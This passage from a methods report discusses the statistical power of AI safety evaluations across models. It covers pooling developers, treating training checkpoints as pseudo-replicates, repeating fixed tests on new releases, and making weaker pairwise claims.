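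Item-level data let other researchers run paired comparisons and correct mistakes. Chandrahas had only average scores when he reanalysed published MMLU results for nine models released by 2024, so he had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were then not significant. A paired test on the actual answers might have found some of those three gaps significant.

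A paper could report the main result of the six-model example in one sentence: "Across six models from one developer, the failure rate fell by 3.0 points per unit of capability, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 2.9 points."

### When the models do not exist

Nobody can test 34 comparable frontier models, let alone 270, so developers and regulators will have to make decisions without meeting that standard. There are four ways to partly make up for the shortage of models.

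Pooling models from many developers increases the sample size but also the scatter. Giving each developer its own baseline level of failure in the regression removes some of that scatter. If that removed half of the variance in a panel with 25 points of scatter, the requirement would still be about 140 models. Pooling is therefore most useful when the trend is large, or when developers' models are more alike than they were in Wang and colleagues' data.

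Developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoints can show how a behaviour develops as one model learns, and a developer could give several of them the same safety training to see whether the more capable ones respond better. But 50 checkpoints from one training run share their data and design, so they are only one case of how training affects safety, and counting them as 50 models would be pseudo-replication. Outsiders can rarely get checkpoints of frontier models.

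Repeating an old test on each new release is slower but more reliable, as long as the team keeps the prompts and settings fixed and uses the same grader for all responses. New models increase both the sample size and the range it covers. Extending the six-model series to 11 models at the same spacing would give about 88% power to detect a slope of 3 points per unit.

A falling failure rate, however, would reach zero first. Starting from an average of 20%, a fall of 3 points per unit would bring the tenth model to 0.5% and the eleventh below zero. To avoid this, the team would have to fit the trend to the odds of failure and include harder prompts from the beginning. A rising failure rate would not reach its limit for many generations, so repeated testing is better at confirming that safety is getting worse than that it keeps improving.

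The last option is to make a weaker claim. If the measured rates in the six-model example lay exactly on the line, the weakest model would have failed 27.5% of the time and the strongest 12.5%. With 100 prompts each, the interval for the difference between them would run from about 4 to 26 percentage points. The team could then say with confidence that its strongest model fails less often than its weakest on prompts like these.
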